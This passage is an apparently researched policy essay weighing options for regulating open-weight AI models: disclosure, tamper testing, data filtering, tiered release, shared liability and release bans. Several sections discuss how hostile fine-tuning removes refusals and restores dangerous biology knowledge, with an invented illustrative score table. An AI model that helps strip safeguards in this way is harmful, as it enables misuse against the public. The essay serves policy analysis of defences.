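The lightest option is to impose no new duties. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft in July, calls on governments to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also calls for protections to be tied to demonstrated harms. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed it, including OpenAI, Meta and EleutherAI, where some of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers worked. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

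Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct, but it is a poor rule for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the harm would be demonstrated only after copies of the model had spread. The signatories also don't explain what evidence would be enough for a restriction not to be premature.

Other proposals would reward developers for safer releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that the US government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting leading AI companies cooperate on security without breaching competition law if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable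 schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

Taxpayers would pay for Hedlin's plan, and neither plan would affect a developer that didn't want the reward. Both plans also need a way to decide which models are safe enough to publish, so they rely on the same tests as a legal duty would.

### Disclosure

Developers of open-weight models publish so little about tampering that a duty to disclose would be a clear improvement. They could report which modifications they tested, how many attempts the testers made, what the worst result was, and which subjects they filtered out of the training data. Reporting this would take little effort for a company that has already done the work. A university that has run no such tests could say so in one sentence. Details that would help an attacker could go only to the regulator.

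The information would help customers choose a model and defenders prepare for it. It could also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, tools or form of release. A regulator could require a new disclosure after the same changes.

Disclosure fails when nobody can check the claims, as is often the case with claims about training data. It also does not prevent a company from publishing a dangerous model and describing the danger accurately.

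### Testing modified versions

In his July essay for Anthropic, Dario Amodei calls on governments to require testing as well as reporting. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to undergo tests before release covering hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

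Amodei opposes a ban on open weights. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. He thinks testing should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds a capability threshold easier to justify in law than a rule about openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm. It also warns that a rich AI company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues more bluntly that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already own the computing power. The exemption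 addresses part of this criticism, but only if the threshold is high enough to spare small developers and low enough to cover dangerous models.

Regulators should test open and closed models in different conditions, even if they treat them alike in other ways. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 60 points on a test of dangerous ability, and a model scores 40 with its safeguards and 70 after modification. The model might reasonably pass if the company hosts it and can keep the safeguards in place, but it would fail as an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it, so it would reach the limit at a lower level of ability as released.

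The quality of the test also matters. Mougan and colleagues say evaluations should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. Counting how often a released open-weight model refuses requests would not be realistic.

The developer pays for these tests, which can cost from about $1,000 in computing for a small model to millions for a study like OpenAI's. Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to how the model compares with the best closed models. Models well below that frontier would need only simplified tests, models level with it would need standardised tests, and models beyond it would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

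A duty to test fails when attackers are more skilled than the testers or find better methods later. The duty also needs a consequence for models that do badly, and Amodei does not specify one. If developers can publish those models anyway, the duty is a disclosure requirement, but if they can't, it is a ban on releasing models that do badly, which is much harder to justify.

### Filtering data or removing modules

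When a test finds that a model has dangerous knowledge, removing that knowledge is less restrictive than withholding the model, because everyone can still use the model for other purposes. The evidence supports a duty to remove such knowledge much more strongly for biology, where filtering worked best, than for hacking.

Filtering adds little to the developer's computing costs. It is a larger burden on scientists who need the missing subject, who would have to get a complete version of the model from a host that could verify their identity. Deletable modules might ease this burden, but no company has yet used them in a commercial model.

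A regulator could require a method, such as filtering out certain documents, or a result, such as keeping the modified model below a set score on a test. Inspectors can check a method more easily, but a developer could comply by using a filter that barely works. Requiring a result leaves developers free to choose the cheapest approach that achieves it, including one nobody has invented yet. Requiring a result is therefore usually better, provided the test is good.

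Either version fails if users supply the missing knowledge as text, or if one skilled group restores it and publishes the altered model. But a duty to meet a result, unlike a duty to filter, could also apply to new releases of models that developers have already trained.

### Staged and tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a tiered system in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Most models would stay fully open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts its health data to approved researchers. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox but not download its weights.

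Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long. They expect developers to pay for vetting and secure access. They acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Researchers would bear much of the cost of restricted access. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most of the studies it assessed that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights. An ordinary API would not have been enough. Approved downloads solve this problem but create another, since a single leak can make the weights public. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

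1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. Approved downloads therefore suit small groups, and sandboxes suit larger ones.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after other people remove its safeguards. A yellow-zone model needs extra safeguards and a staged or restricted release. If a model crosses a red line, for example because it could help too much with a biological attack, the developer suspends its release until a new evaluation.

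The zones also depend on conditions outside the model. Tse and colleagues consider what a model makes possible, who might misuse it and where people will use it, and weigh these against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that was too dangerous to publish might become acceptable once companies that make synthetic DNA had to check every order. This is sensible, but it gives whoever sets the zones a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework as guidance for developers, and one developer, Z.ai, helped produce it.

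The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. The model must meet the green zone's standard when the developer releases the weights, or the developer has only postponed the risk. Postponing it may be worthwhile for hacking, but would achieve little for biology unless the developer also removed the dangerous knowledge.

### Hosts, modifiers and users

*Responsibility follows control* (2026), by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that the debate pays too much attention to the decision to release a model. Harm also depends on who modifies the model, what data and tools they connect it to, and whether a person must approve its actions. He would therefore make developers responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are sound, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

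He draws a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar may be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. Each rule applies to someone who can prevent some accidents, though no single rule prevents them all.

This approach works well for accidents and careless companies. A business that fine-tunes a model for its customers can cheaply check whether the refusals still work, and a company that lets an AI agent delete files can require human approval. Each business would pay for its own checks. Testing would be more demanding for hosting sites because, as Casper and colleagues note, tampering tests take a lot of computation. A site could reduce the computation by testing only models that reached a certain number of downloads, though it would then miss dangerous models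 with few downloads.

Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. A criminal running a private copy has the most direct control over the harm but will ignore any legal duty. The last law-abiding person who could have prevented the harm may be the developer who published the weights. Matching duties to control therefore supports strict duties on developers of the most dangerous models. Drupal's founder, who favours open weights, accepts that release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over such a model.

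The law is not yet settled on how to divide responsibility for harm caused with open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent on whether a company would be negligent if its open-weight model later enabled a large attack. Tse and colleagues also treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

### A bar on release

Drupal's founder would let a government block a model's release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud would not qualify. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would.

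Both conditions fit the proportionality test. The requirement that the harm be catastrophic helps justify the burden on everyone who would have used the model. The requirement that a ban actually reduce the danger addresses suitability. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises this issue by asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only makes it less convenient to obtain. A ban must also be necessary, so a regulator should first ask whether the developer could remove the dangerous part and publish the rest.

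The comparison with existing models needs a fixed baseline. Otherwise, a series of models could each pass because each adds only a little risk to the one before. A ban on releasing a model would also fail if a foreign company published an equivalent one a month later, unless that month gave defenders time they badly needed.

### Two models of equal ability

Consider two models with 300 billion weights, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. One developer used all the data and relied on refusal training. The other filtered out dangerous biology, used some of the remaining text twice to make up the length, and then added the same refusal training. By the formula used earlier, training each model took

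6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The test scores below are invented, but the pattern follows the filtering experiments. The biology test is multiple choice, and guessing scores 25%.

| Measurement | Refusal training only | Filtered data and refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| General ability | 80% | 80% |
| Dangerous requests answered, as released | 2% | 2% |
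| Dangerous biology, without refusals | 75% | 27% |
| Dangerous biology, after $10,000 of hostile fine-tuning | 76% | 38% |
| Hacking tasks solved, without refusals | 40% | 40% |

A rule based only on computation imposes the same duties on both developers, because both models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Counting refusals before release doesn't distinguish the models either. The second developer has paid for a filter, and perhaps lost some customers in biology, but gets no regulatory benefit.

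China's draft export rules have a similar weakness. The Indian Express observes that their criteria seem to target capable models rather than the riskiest ones. Removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model with three trillion weights would still leave it above the draft's size threshold.

A rule about tested controllability would ask how dangerous each model could become within a given budget. If *D* is the score on a dangerous subject and θ the model's weights, a developer could publish the model when

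*D*(attack(θ)) ≤ *T* for every tested attack that costs no more than *C*

where the regulator chooses the limit *T* and the budget *C*. With *T* at 45% and *C* at $10,000, the filtered model passes in biology and the other fails. The developer of the failing model could remove the knowledge, keep the model on its own servers, or show that the test had overstated the danger.

The filtered model does not pass every test. It is as good at hacking as the unfiltered model, so both need the same treatment for that risk. The filtered model might also do much better at biology if given the relevant papers, and a good test would provide them. The regulator would then have to judge how much the model added to what a person could learn from the papers alone.

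The choice of *C* matters. At the prices used earlier, one fine-tuning run on 300 million tokens would take about 375 processor-hours and cost about $1,100 for a model of this size, so forty runs would cost about $45,000. A budget of $10,000, enough for about nine runs, is a reasonable assumption for a lone attacker but not for a well-funded group that might publish the result. For a subject as dangerous as pandemic viruses, the regulator should assume the larger budget, and the filtered model could then fail too.

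A regulator could still use a computation threshold to decide who must take the test, with a cheap screening test for dangerous abilities to catch smaller models that the threshold misses. Each developer's duties would then depend on the test results rather than on computation.

### Objections to conditions on release

The condition above limits how dangerous the modified model can be, so a model with no dangerous abilities meets it even if anyone can remove the model's refusals. Nearly all open-weight models would probably meet it this way. Some critics would still call a condition of this kind a ban under another name, since Tse and colleagues acknowledge that current safeguards typically fail under tampering. That criticism would be right if the law required refusals to survive every attack, because no developer could comply.

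The objection is more convincing for the strongest models' hacking skills, because developers don't know how to remove these skills without making the models worse at programming. A strict limit on them could keep the best open models from being released. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries. If a regulator sets a limit that no capable model can meet, it should defend the limit as a ban on release, with the evidence a ban requires.

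Developers may also optimise for the test. A company could filter out the facts in a known set of questions and leave the rest of the subject in place, or test the model with weak attacks. Keeping some questions and attacks secret would make this harder, as would letting outside testers choose the methods. But secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to challenge a result, so an independent reviewer should be able to see the test. With open weights, anyone can repeat the test on the same model after release, so a company that cheated would risk exposure. By then it would be too late to recall the copies, but the threat of a penalty could still discourage cheating.

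National rules can't bind every developer. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that most of the companies releasing the most capable open weights are outside the US government's reach. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

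Beijing seems to see a need for limits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could release basic abilities freely, frontier abilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The Wire China cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbs on foreign access, with options up to a ban on public release. China's motives are partly economic, and its tests may not measure what other governments care about. Even so, two countries that both review their strongest models have something to negotiate over. Hedlin adds that an agreement would be easier if America had frontier open-weight models, because both sides would then give up something comparable.

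Without an international agreement, a domestic ban could leave dangerous models available from abroad while holding back local developers. Testing depends less on such an agreement, because a government can test a foreign model as soon as its weights are public, warn defenders, and stop domestic companies from hosting it if the results are bad enough.

The people who would lose most from restrictions on open-weight models may have no say in them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, compiled by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some of the projects concern computing or data, so they don't all depend on open weights, but many governments clearly want AI that a foreign company can't switch off. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October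 2026, treats China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from the country's long support for open-weight models. The Indian Express notes that the draft leaves access through APIs unrestricted, which would keep foreign users dependent on Chinese providers.

Narrow conditions would reduce this disadvantage. A hospital or farming service rarely needs the most capable model, and nobody can take away the open-weight models it already has. If the concern is limited to one subject, such as virology, other countries could still get a version of the model that leaves that subject out. Their safety institutes could be given supervised access to the complete version and help set the limits, since a pandemic would affect those countries too.

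Open weights don't guarantee independence. An essay in Lawfare compares China's open models to the telecoms equipment China once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its Chinese supplier, and regaining some bargaining power took years and a rival Chinese company. A country that can download a model is still exposed if it relies on one foreign supplier for the chips, software and next version. It would be more exposed, though, if a new rule in Washington or Beijing also stopped it from downloading the model.
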